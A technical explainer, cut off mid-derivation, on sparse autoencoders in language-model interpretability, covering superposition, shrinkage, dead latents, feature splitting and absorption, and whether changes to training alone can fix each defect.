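# Whether failure modes of sparse autoencoders can be removed by changes to training alone

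## What a sparse autoencoder does, and what counts as a change to training

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It expresses each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, and researchers try to interpret each direction as a concept, such as French text or words that start with S. Most work with SAEs concerns language models and belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a trained network performs. Since 2023 researchers have found a series of defects in SAEs, several of which they at first described as fundamental. Whether a better training procedure could remove these defects depends on what causes each one, and on what "training" and "fundamental" mean.

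### Activations, features and superposition

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector of numbers and passes the vector through a stack of layers. The numbers at a given layer are called the model's activations. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research still uses, the vector has 768 entries.

SAE research assumes that such vectors hold information in the way described by the linear representation hypothesis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines this roughly as the hypothesis that the activation is approximately a sum in which each property of the input contributes its own fixed direction, scaled by how strongly the property is present. A property that the network represents in this way is called a feature.

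A space of 768 dimensions has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly represents far more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent the extra features by using directions that are not all perpendicular to each other.

Shi and colleagues give an example with three features in only two dimensions. The features' directions each have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. If the first feature is active with strength 1 and the others are inactive, measuring the activation along the three directions gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Setting the negative readings to zero recovers the features' strengths exactly, so three features fit into two dimensions without error as long as only one is active at a time. If two are active at strength 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, and both features are recovered at half strength. If all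 three are equally active, the directions cancel, and no method could distinguish the result from an input with no active features. Superposition therefore requires features to be sparse, meaning absent from most inputs.

The same drawing shows why single neurons can be hard to interpret. If each of the two coordinates is a neuron and the first feature lies along the horizontal axis, the horizontal neuron has the value 1 when the first feature is active and −1/2 when either of the others is. It responds to all three features, so it is polysemantic. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues gave this as their motive in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They reasoned that if features lie along overlapping directions rather than along neurons, one should look for those directions.

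Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. If two perpendicular features are rotated by 45 degrees relative to two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, on the forum LessWrong, describes other ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, such as when the network represents features non-linearly.

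In late 2026 several researchers questioned whether neurons are as hard to read as had been thought. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, offers as a working hypothesis that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early polysemantic neurons, some of which he had helped to find. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had estimated that only about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9 percent, though they grant that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning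 to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had reported that neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs.

Cammarata warns that his percentages depend on the threshold for "one job" and on how weak an activation can be and still count. The results also concern neurons inside the model's feed-forward blocks, while many SAEs work on the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. There is less reason to expect the coordinates of that vector to line up with concepts. If the neuron results hold up, they weaken the case for using SAEs on feed-forward blocks, but they do not show what causes the defects in SAEs or what would repair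 them.

### The equations and the loss

Let x be an activation vector with d entries. The encoder of an SAE computes

z = σ(Ex + b)

and the decoder computes

x̂ = Dz + c

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of x, E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is an activation function that sets most entries to zero. Each of the n entries of z is a latent. Row i of E determines when latent i fires, and column i of D is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The columns of D form the dictionary, and n is its width, usually several times d or more. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. That number is not a count of GPT-4's features, because the experimenter picks the width and a latent is at best an estimate of a feature.

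The activation function works on the pre-activations, the entries of Ex + b. Four choices recur:

- ReLU leaves positive pre-activations as they are and sets negative ones to zero.
- TopK leaves the k largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK applies the same selection across a whole batch of inputs, so that k holds only on average.
- JumpReLU leaves a pre-activation as it is if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent, and otherwise sets it to zero.

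For the ReLU version the standard loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all latent activations, multiplied by a coefficient λ that the experimenter chooses. Raising λ makes the codes sparser but the reconstructions worse. Researchers want to limit L0, the average number of latents active on one input, but they penalize the sum instead because a count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. TopK and BatchTopK fix the count directly and need no penalty. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the loss in a more general form, with any sparsity penalty as the second term and an optional auxiliary term meant to make sure that all latents fire.

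Reports on SAEs usually give L0 together with explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared reconstruction error to the total variance of the activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, but a score near 1 can be badly misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few extremely large activation values put nearly all the variance along a single direction. Their SAEs for the model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside that direction.

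Even an accurate reconstruction score would not be enough to judge an SAE. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per input, by having a latent for every possible direction, and it would reveal no structure. The loss measures reconstruction and sparsity, but it has no term for whether latents match features, which is what researchers want.

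### Three kinds of repair

The reported failures came to the fore in roughly the following order:

- activations that come out too small (shrinkage);
- latents that never fire (dead latents);
- one feature divided among several latents (feature splitting);
- general latents with gaps in their coverage (feature absorption);
- structure that the reconstruction leaves out (the residual, or dark matter);
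- dictionaries that differ from one random starting point to the next (seed instability);
- weak results on practical tasks;
- correlated features mixed into one latent (feature hedging);
- codes less accurate than the dictionary would allow (the amortisation gap);
- poor recovery of features that experimenters had built into synthetic data;
- benchmarks too noisy to register an improvement.

Proposed repairs differ in how much of the SAE they change. A change to training alone alters the loss, the schedule, the initialisation, the optimiser or the data, but leaves the form of the encoder and decoder unchanged. The Matryoshka loss is a clear example. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso define it, it sums the reconstruction errors of nested groups of latents (the first m₁, the first m₂ and so on up to the full width), so each group has to reconstruct the input by itself. After training, the SAE uses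 the same two equations as before, without the nesting.

A change to the encoder alters how the SAE computes its latents when in use. Matching pursuit, for example, doesn't use the matrix E. It picks the dictionary direction along which the input has the largest projection, subtracts that projection, and repeats the process on the remainder, for k steps in total. The result is still a weighted sum of dictionary directions, but each step depends on the previous ones, so the latents can't be computed in one pass.

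A change of model class means no longer representing activations as a sum of single directions. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange days and months in circles, each within a plane. An SAE can only approximate a circle with several directions, whereas a decomposition whose units are planes or curved surfaces could represent it as one unit.

The borders between these categories are a convention, and some well-known repairs are hard to place. TopK counts as a change to the encoder because the same weights with ReLU in place of TopK would give different latents, even though Gao and colleagues left the decoder unchanged and the encoder still runs in a single pass. TopK also removes the sparsity penalty from the loss, so when a TopK SAE beats a ReLU one, we cannot tell from the comparison alone which of the two changes caused the improvement.

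Changes to the input are harder to classify. A mild one, subtracting the average activation μ before training, is a change to training alone because it does not alter what the finished SAE can express. E(x − μ) + b equals Ex + (b − Eμ), which is the old encoder with a different offset. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) shows that subtracting the mean matters a great deal in some models. Ordinary training could in principle find the same offset, but in the worst-affected models it does so far too slowly.

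Delisle and Tan go further and remove the whole dominant direction. They train the SAE on what remains, and at the end they add the removed part back:

x̂ = μ + c + Dz + P(x − μ)

where P projects onto the dominant direction. The last term is new. It is a coefficient that the system reads straight off the input, on every input, outside the sparse code. Strictly, then, the form has changed. Yet a ReLU SAE could produce the same output by giving two latents to that direction, one for each sign, and for this reason the method fits best among changes to training. The equivalence is looser for the TopK SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, since there the two latents would have to compete for a place on every input. The free coefficient does not explain most of the benefit either. When they took one sparse latent away to pay for it, 68 to 80 percent of the gain in reconstruction outside the dominant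 direction remained in three of the models they tested, and 99.4 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Three meanings of "fundamental"

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes "fundamental theoretical issues" that hinder using SAEs robustly and at scale. Its evidence supports two separate claims, and neither rules out fixing these issues by changing training.

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in hundreds of SAEs and found it in every one. Their results suggested that varying width or sparsity would not remove it. This is a strong result about a particular family of SAEs, but varying width and λ leaves the form of the loss unchanged, so a different loss might still remove absorption.

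The other claim is that the defect is present at the optimum of the loss. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in a simple setting where one feature fires only when another does. More data or a better optimiser may not help with such a defect, and may make it worse, because the defect lowers the loss. A change to training may still fix it, since the loss is part of training.

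Arguments about the optimum are also a limited guide to real SAEs, because training may not reach it. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports experiments on the same kind of feature pair, where theory predicts that the two features merge into one latent. SAEs trained with a standard optimiser did not merge the pair or recover the two features separately in any of the 165 settings tested. In a separate check, doubling the number of updates did not change the result. So a defect that theory predicts at the optimum may not appear in practice, and a defect that does appear may come from the optimiser or the starting point rather than the optimum.

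The word also has a stronger sense, in which a defect affects every sparse sum of single directions, whatever the loss or encoder. By definition, no change to training or to the encoder can remove such a defect. Curved features are the obvious candidates, but Shi and colleagues note that curvature alone does not prove that some reconstruction error must remain however wide the dictionary grows, since more latents can trace a curve more finely. The reconstruction might become arbitrarily good while a single concept is still spread over dozens of latents.

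## Shrunken activations and dead latents: the first failures and their repairs

The first two defects to attract attention were shrinkage, in which active latents had values that were systematically too small, and dead latents, the many latents that were zero on every input. Researchers largely solved shrinkage during 2024, mainly by changing the encoder. Changes in training alone have mostly fixed dead latents, although very wide and very sparse dictionaries still have many.

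### Why the penalty shrinks activations

Shrinkage follows directly from the standard loss, whose second term, λ‖z‖₁, researchers call the L1 penalty. Suppose that a feature is present with strength a, and that one latent has exactly the right decoder direction, with length 1. If the latent takes the value z, the loss is

(a − z)² + λz

Its derivative with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ, which equals zero at

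z = a − λ/2

With a = 1 and λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest at 0.8, where it is 0.36, compared with 0.4 at the correct value of 1. The reduction is the same at every strength, so weak features lose proportionally more. A feature of strength 0.4 comes out at half its size, and one of strength 0.2 or less disappears. More data or a better optimiser would not fix this, because the shrunken value is the optimum. Lowering λ would reduce the shrinkage, but more latents would then fire on each input.

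The calculation assumes that decoder directions have length 1. Without a rule like this, halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction would halve the penalty without changing the output. To prevent this, researchers either fix the lengths at 1 or multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

### Repairs for shrinkage

In the earliest repair, from February 2024, researchers took a trained SAE, froze its encoder, gave each latent a scaling factor, and trained the factors and the decoder without the penalty. In tests on Pythia-70M, a small open language model, the original reconstructions had on average less than 90 percent of the length of the true activations in all but the last layer. Fine-tuning cut the squared error by about 9 percent and removed about 24 percent of the harm to the model's predictions caused by replacing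 its activations with reconstructions. The encoder had to stay frozen because far more latents fired when it trained without a penalty. Multiplying each latent's decoder direction by its scaling factor gives an SAE of the ordinary form, so this repair changes only the training.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the encoder instead. They pointed out that the encoder has two jobs, deciding which latents are active and estimating how strongly, and that only the decision needs a sparsity penalty. A Gated SAE does the jobs separately:

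z = 1[Gx + g > 0] ⊙ ReLU(Mx + m)

The first factor is 1 for latents that pass the gate and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Each row of G has the same direction as the matching row of M but can differ in length, so the encoder needs few extra parameters. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive values of Gx + g. The step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so an extra loss term trains the gate by penalizing the error when those positive values are used to reconstruct the input through a frozen copy of the decoder.

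Rajamanoharan, Conmy and their co-authors tested this on Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B and a one-layer model. Training a Gated SAE takes up to 50 percent more computation, so they compared Gated SAEs with standard SAEs that were 50 percent wider. The Gated SAEs showed essentially no shrinkage in their reconstructions, and at many sites they needed only half as many active latents for the same fidelity.

Correcting the sizes of activations accounted for only a small part of that gain. In an experiment on the one-layer model, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of a standard SAE and learned only a new scale and offset for each active latent's activation. This removed the shrinkage but closed little of the gap to the Gated SAE. The L1 penalty had evidently also led the standard SAE to learn worse directions, which rescaling could not fix.

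Gao and colleagues found something similar with TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. They kept the decoder and the encoder's choice of active latents fixed, then solved for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU SAEs, these values were larger on average than the encoder's, as one would expect if the penalty had shrunk the encoder's values. In TopK SAEs, the corrections were smaller and had no upward bias. Correcting the values closed only part of the ReLU SAEs' gap with TopK.

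JumpReLU SAEs keep a sparsity penalty but apply it to the number of active latents, even though that count gives no useful gradient on any single input. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, got around this by considering the average over all inputs. The averaged loss changes smoothly, and its derivative with respect to a latent's threshold θ is

(I − λ) · p(θ)

Here p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, and I is the average reconstruction benefit of the latent on those borderline inputs. Training raises the threshold if this benefit is smaller than λ, which silences the latent on those inputs, and lowers the threshold if the benefit is larger. The derivative is estimated from the inputs in each batch whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around θ.

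The *Jumping Ahead* experiments used dictionaries of 131,000 latents on three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At equal L0, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs and at least as well as TopK SAEs. Five human raters found all three kinds of latent about equally interpretable. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fire on over 10 percent of tokens than Gated SAEs did. Such latents tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06 percent of the dictionary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider it plausible that Gated SAEs are close to the best possible without these latents. If so, part of JumpReLU's advantage depends on them.

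### Can a different loss remove shrinkage?

Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs all change the encoder. Changing only the loss is harder because shrinkage comes partly from the penalty and partly from the ReLU encoder, which has to use one number both to screen out noise and to set the size of the activation. Suppose that a latent's pre-activation equals the feature's strength when the feature is present, but that other features can push it as high as 0.3 when the feature is absent. A ReLU encoder can remove these false activations by lowering its offset by 0.3, but then strengths of 1 and 2 come out as 0.7 and 1.7. A scaling factor that restores the 0.7 to 1 turns the 1.7 into about 2.4. A JumpReLU with its threshold at 0.3 returns 1 and 2 exactly.

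Some methods still keep the ReLU encoder. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, describe p-annealing, which produces an ordinary ReLU SAE but replaces each activation in the penalty with its p-th power and lowers p from 1 towards 0 during training. As p falls, the penalty depends less on the size of an activation and more on whether the latent is active at all.

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ReLU SAEs with another penalty, one that nearly vanishes for latents with high average activation. On Pythia-70M, standard L1 training had shrunk activations by up to about 25 percent. With about 128 active latents, their SAE scored 0.876 on a shrinkage measure where higher is better, against 0.954 for TopK. The remaining shrinkage may come partly from a small penalty on squared activations, added for other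 reasons. On this evidence, a better loss reduces shrinkage a good deal, but changing the encoder removes more of it.

### Crosscoders: shrinkage that changed a scientific conclusion

In crosscoders, shrinkage led to wrong conclusions about what a model had learned. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained jointly on two models, for example a base model and the chat model fine-tuned from it. Each latent has one activation, f, and two decoder directions, one for each model. If the base direction has length zero, the latent appears to represent something that exists only in the chat model. Researchers had hoped to find what chat training adds by collecting these "chat-only" latents.

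*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the L1 penalty produces false chat-only latents. The penalty on a latent is its activation times the summed lengths of its two decoder directions.

The first problem, which they call Complete Shrinkage, follows from applying the calculation above to each model separately. With λ = 0.4, a concept with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model shrinks to 0.8 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The base model does represent the concept, but the crosscoder leaves it in the base model's reconstruction error.

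In the other, Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder does reconstruct the concept in the base model, but with different latents. The penalty doesn't prevent this because it is a plain sum, which is exactly the same for one latent with two directions as for a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire together. Under BatchTopK, the pair would use two of the limited number of active latents instead of one.

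To test for both problems, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly chat-only latent and measured how well its chat direction, suitably scaled, explained the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and, separately, the part it missed. They trained one crosscoder with L1 and one with BatchTopK on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, both with an L0 of about 100. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed the test, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's passed.

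Minder and colleagues found further support in a causal experiment. They ranked the latents by how chat-specific they appeared from their decoder lengths. They then added groups of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much of the gap to the real chat model's predictions this closed. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half of the ranking closed 50 percent of the gap near the start of a response, and the bottom half only 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes did worse.

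The BatchTopK crosscoder captured no more of the difference between the models than the L1 crosscoder did, but it sorted that information better. When Minder and colleagues added all the latents, both crosscoders closed about 78 percent of the gap near the start of a response and 59 percent over whole responses. Using the new test to pick out the useful latents in the L1 crosscoder gave results almost as good as BatchTopK's, so here better measurement could replace much of the repair. Neither crosscoder can distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that became active in new situations.

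### Why dead latents stay dead

A latent that is inactive on every input is hard to revive by ordinary training. When a ReLU latent's pre-activation is negative, the ReLU's slope is zero, so the latent's encoder row gets no gradient. Its decoder direction gets none either, because that gradient is proportional to the latent's activation, which is also zero. TopK has the same effect on latents outside the k largest. A dead latent can therefore return only if changes elsewhere in the SAE happen to revive it.

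*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new weights that point towards inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. Ghost gradients, another Anthropic method, give dead latents an artificial training signal. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) included a note on latents dying in very wide autoencoders.

Gao and colleagues used a similar method, an auxiliary loss called AuxK. They count a latent as dead once it has not activated for 10 million tokens. On each input, AuxK takes the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512, and trains them to reconstruct the error left by the live latents. The loss has a weight of about 1/32 and adds about 10 percent to training compute.

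Gao and colleagues also started each encoder row parallel to its decoder direction, so that each latent initially responded to the same direction it wrote, and then let the two diverge during training. Without such measures, they found that up to 90 percent of latents were dead in a 2-million-latent SAE on GPT-2 small. With both measures, only 7 percent were dead in their 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4.

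Raising λ gradually from zero over the first 5 percent of training also worked, according to an April 2024 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication. Fewer than 1 percent of latents were dead at the end, and the researchers no longer needed resampling or ghost gradients. But width still mattered. Gao and colleagues note that a 34-million-latent SAE from Anthropic that year had only 12 million live latents, so about 65 percent were dead.

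All of these are changes to training alone. By mid-2024, dead latents in language models looked like a problem that good practice could solve. Three explanations for why latents die were proposed in 2026, and each leads to a different repair.

### Latents that are dead before training begins

Simon and colleagues found almost no dead latents in SAEs trained on GPT-2, but 72 percent were dead in SAEs trained with the same settings on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The rate also varied between 20 and 80 percent across the layers of the protein model ESM3. Since the SAE settings were the same each time, they looked for the cause in the activations.

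In the affected layers, a few dimensions have large values that hardly change from input to input. These outliers make the average activation, μ, very large. The pre-activation of a latent with encoder row w is initially

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The first term, w · μ, is the same on every input. If it is strongly negative, no input can make the latent fire. If it is strongly positive, the latent fires on every input. In a TopK SAE, the same few latents then fill all k places on every input, so most latents with a positive constant term never fire either.

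Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by γ, the size of the mean divided by the size of the variation around it. They derive that the share of latents whose pre-activation is negative on all of N inputs should be about

Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. At γ = 1 the share is about one in 100,000. At γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, it is 39 percent, and it approaches 50 percent as γ grows. TopK raises the total much further. For 8,192 latents with 64 active, the corresponding formula gives about 98 percent at γ = 15. Simon and colleagues measured 98 percent dead latents at initialisation on AlphaFold3.

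The derivation assumes that variation is normally distributed, but in real activations it often isn't. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ still correlated strongly with initial death rates, with a rank correlation of 0.82 for latents that were always negative and 0.89 for those that never reached the top k.

The analysis also explains why auxiliary losses fail in the worst cases. Simon and colleagues' version of AuxK applies a ReLU to the dead latents first, so latents with negative pre-activations get no signal from it and can recover only as the SAE's bias learns the mean. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias, these latents never recovered. Even when trained, the bias covered only 50 to 70 percent of the distance to the mean in 2 million steps at γ of 30 or more. AuxK mainly helps by stopping more latents from going negative during training, which matters at moderate γ but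 not when most latents start out dead.

Starting the bias at the mean prevents almost all dead latents. In a middle layer of ESM3, about 75 percent of latents were dead after ordinary training and about 25 percent with AuxK, but almost none were with a centred start. The revived latents were also useful, as a centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 captured 73.

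Centring failed only in the genomic model Evo1, where 58 percent of latents were still dead after training. Four directions out of 4,096 hold 99 percent of the variance in Evo1's activations, so only latents aligned with those directions reach the top k. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction eliminated these dead latents. The encoder and decoder weights can absorb this rescaling, so it too counts as a change to training alone.

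Outliers do not explain all dead latents. GPT-2 has a γ below 1, so outliers cannot account for the 90 percent of latents that Gao and colleagues found dead in a GPT-2 SAE with a width of 2 million. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model in their comparison, and they note that high learning rates or strong sparsity penalties can kill latents that start out alive.

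### "Feature starvation" and the elastic net

Chaudhry and colleagues call dead latents "feature starvation" and describe them as a "fundamental optimization-geometric pathology" of SAEs with an L1 penalty. Their argument concerns dictionaries with many nearly parallel directions. Suppose two latents have identical directions and a feature of strength 1 is present. Activations of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or one half each reconstruct it equally well and have the same L1 penalty. If the directions differ very slightly, a tiny change in the input can switch the best solution from one latent to the other. A single-pass encoder cannot follow such jumps, and latents that it fails to activate stop receiving gradients.

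Their remedy, the adaptive elastic net, changes the penalty in two ways. It adds a small multiple of the sum of squared activations. That sum is 1 if one latent carries the whole feature but 1/2 if the two share it equally, so there is a single best set of activations, which changes smoothly with the input. It also gives each latent its own L1 weight, which is low if the latent's recent average activation is high. The encoder remains an ordinary ReLU, so the proposed solution changes only training, even though the problem is called "fundamental".

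Chaudhry and colleagues compared their method with TopK on synthetic data and on two language models. On synthetic data with very similar feature directions and an L0 of 16, dead latents fell from 97.7 to 40.9 percent. The results on language models were more mixed:

| Model and approximate L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, elastic net | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
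| Pythia-70M, 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia-70M, 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

On Llama at an L0 of 32, the elastic-net SAE has more live latents than TopK but explains less than half as much of the variance. The TopK baseline is also weaker than the version in common use, because Chaudhry and colleagues trained every method without an auxiliary loss. The 80 to 88 percent figure therefore applies to TopK without its usual auxiliary loss.

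The theory attributes dead latents to the L1 penalty, but TopK, which has no such penalty, had the most dead latents in three of the four comparisons. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the more even use of latents on Pythia to heavier penalties on highly active latents, but their formula gives those latents the lightest penalties. If their loss does spread activity more evenly, the squared term is more likely to be the reason. Their experiments support the claim that near-parallel directions make dead latents more common, but provide less evidence on whether L1 is the cause.

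### Aligned training

Brzozowski and Chung start from what they call the alignment score, the inner product of a latent's encoder row and its decoder direction. In existing SAEs, the scores form two clusters, one of well-aligned latents and one near zero. A simple case suggests that the ideal score is 1. If a single latent reconstructs an input perfectly, the input equals s·d, where s is the latent's activation and d is its decoder direction. The encoder must then return s when given s·d, which requires the encoder row's inner product with d to be 1.

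Aligned training imposes this value on every latent throughout training. For a freely trainable vector v, the encoder row is

v + ((1 − v · d) / ‖d‖²) d

If d = (1, 0) and v = (0.3, 0.5), the encoder row is (1, 0.5). Its component along d is fixed, but the component perpendicular to d is free. Weight tying, an older method, removes this freedom by making the encoder an exact transpose of the decoder. In Brzozowski and Chung's tests, weight tying also reduced dead latents but made reconstruction worse, plausibly because an encoder sometimes has to point partly away from neighbouring features to ignore them. After training, an aligned SAE is an ordinary SAE with particular weights, so this is again a change to training alone.

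Brzozowski and Chung tested the method on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. With about 4,000 latents, standard ReLU SAEs had roughly 20 percent dead latents, while aligned SAEs had almost none and reconstructed activations better. The method also reduced dead latents in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 65,000 latents, and in longer training on 500 million tokens. P-annealing alone left about 27 percent of latents dead, but combining it with the method left almost none.

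The method also made dictionaries more stable. Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of SAEs from different random starting points, matched each latent in one with its most similar latent in the other, and averaged the similarities. Aligned TopK SAEs scored higher than standard ones from early in training. Brzozowski and Chung attribute this to the constraint, which leaves fewer ways for the encoder and decoder to differ. Some of the gain may simply come from having fewer dead latents, because a latent that dies early keeps a nearly random decoder direction, which will match nothing in the other dictionary and so lowers the average.

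It is less clear that aligned latents are better. In existing SAEs, the alignment score correlates only moderately (0.32) with automated ratings of interpretability. On a test of removing one concept without damaging another, aligned SAEs did consistently better on Pythia but slightly worse on Gemma at L0 values up to about 110. The evidence covers only two fairly small models.

### Rare latents in wide, sparse dictionaries

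The hardest remaining cases combine a wide dictionary with a low L0. Each input then trains only a few latents, so a latent for a rare feature may be trained on very few examples. Chaudhry and colleagues trained their 131,072-latent SAEs on about 400 million tokens of Llama activations. A feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens would have appeared about 40 times. They suggest that some of their remaining dead latents are due to this shortage of examples, not to a failure of optimisation.

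More data would help, but the amount needed grows with width. Gao and colleagues found that on GPT-4 the number of tokens needed for training to converge rises roughly as the width to the power 0.65, so doubling the width takes about 1.6 times as many tokens. If k stays the same, each latent is active on about a fifth fewer tokens on average over the course of training. They point out that this trend cannot continue indefinitely, because each latent would eventually receive almost no training signal. They lacked the compute to train their own 16-million-latent SAE to convergence.

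Rare concepts also make dead latents hard to identify. If a latent responds correctly to a concept that appears on average once in 20 million tokens, and appearances are independent, there is a 61 percent chance that it does not activate for 10 million tokens and counts as dead. Resampling it would destroy a latent that works. A longer test would prevent some of these errors, but at the largest widths researchers do not know how many inactive latents are useless and how many respond to rare inputs.

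## Feature splitting and absorption: why the sparsity penalty rewards them

Feature splitting and absorption concern what a latent responds to, whereas shrinkage and dead latents concern how strongly latents fire, or whether they fire at all. In feature splitting, several narrow latents each represent part of a feature that one general latent could represent. In feature absorption, the general latent exists but does not fire on some inputs where its feature is present, because a more specific latent represents the feature there. Both can lower the loss even when the dictionary has enough latents for every feature to have its own.

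### Splitting with and without structure in the data

Chanin and colleagues give a simple example of splitting from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. One of these SAEs has two latents for tokens that start with L, one for the lowercase letter and one for the capital. This split does little harm, since both latents are easy to find and describe. It may well reflect a distinction the model itself makes.

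Other splits are harder to defend. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 small's activations for sentences like "After Anna and Paul sat down, Paul handed the menu to", which the model should complete with "Anna". The model relies partly on whether the recipient's name comes first or second. Two latents would be enough to represent this, but in one attention head the SAEs used ten or more. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences with the same name order. These sets hardly overlapped and had no clear meaning. When Makelov and colleagues changed the random starting point or the training data, similar latents appeared more often than chance would predict, so overfitting doesn't fully explain the splitting.

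To see whether the loss alone could cause such splitting, they constructed data with only two true features. Each data point is

x = ±μ + ε

where a coin flip decides the sign, μ is a fixed vector of length 2, and ε is random noise with variance 1 in each of 100 dimensions. The natural dictionary has two latents, one pointing along μ and the other along −μ. SAEs with only two latents did find approximately this solution when λ was between 1 and 3.

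Makelov and colleagues compared the best version of this two-latent dictionary with an untrained 1,000-latent dictionary. They drew 1,000 random points from the data distribution, used scaled copies as encoder rows and unit-length copies as decoder directions, and gave every latent the same negative offset. They tuned only the scale for each λ. The random dictionary had a lower total loss at every λ they tried up to about 7, beyond which the two-latent SAE hardly fires. More training data would not reverse this result, because the comparison estimates the loss over the whole distribution. Wide SAEs they trained on the same data also learned solutions with many active latents.

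This is probably because most of x is noise. The average squared length of x is 104, with 4 from μ and 100 from the noise. Latents along ±μ can reconstruct only one direction, so they leave an average squared error of at least 99. A random latent tends to fire when the noise in an input resembles the noise in its own vector, so it can reconstruct some of what the two-latent dictionary misses. It also fires more often on inputs from its own cluster, which makes it look like a fragment of a true feature.

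The experiment therefore shows that the loss can favour many latents when only two features exist, but it shows this only for data in which those features account for about 4 percent of the squared length. It does not measure how much of the splitting in real dictionaries has this cause.

### How absorption lowers the penalty

Absorption involves a parent feature and a child feature that is present only when the parent is. For example, "starts with S" is a parent of "is the word *short*". Let the directions of the parent and the child be perpendicular unit vectors w1 and w2, and let each feature have strength 1 when present. The possible inputs are then w1 (the parent alone, with probability p10), w1 + w2 (both, with probability p11) and zero (neither).

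Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs with two ReLU latents and no offsets:

- the encoder rows are w1 − δw2 and w2;
- the decoder columns are w1 and w2 + δw1.

Here δ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the degree of absorption. At δ = 0, each latent matches one feature.

When the parent is present alone, the first latent has the value 1 and the second has the value 0, so the output is w1. When both features are present, the latents have the values 1 − δ and 1, and the output is

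(1 − δ)w1 + (w2 + δw1) = w1 + w2

Reconstruction is perfect for every δ. The average L1 penalty, before multiplication by λ, is

p11(2 − δ) + p10

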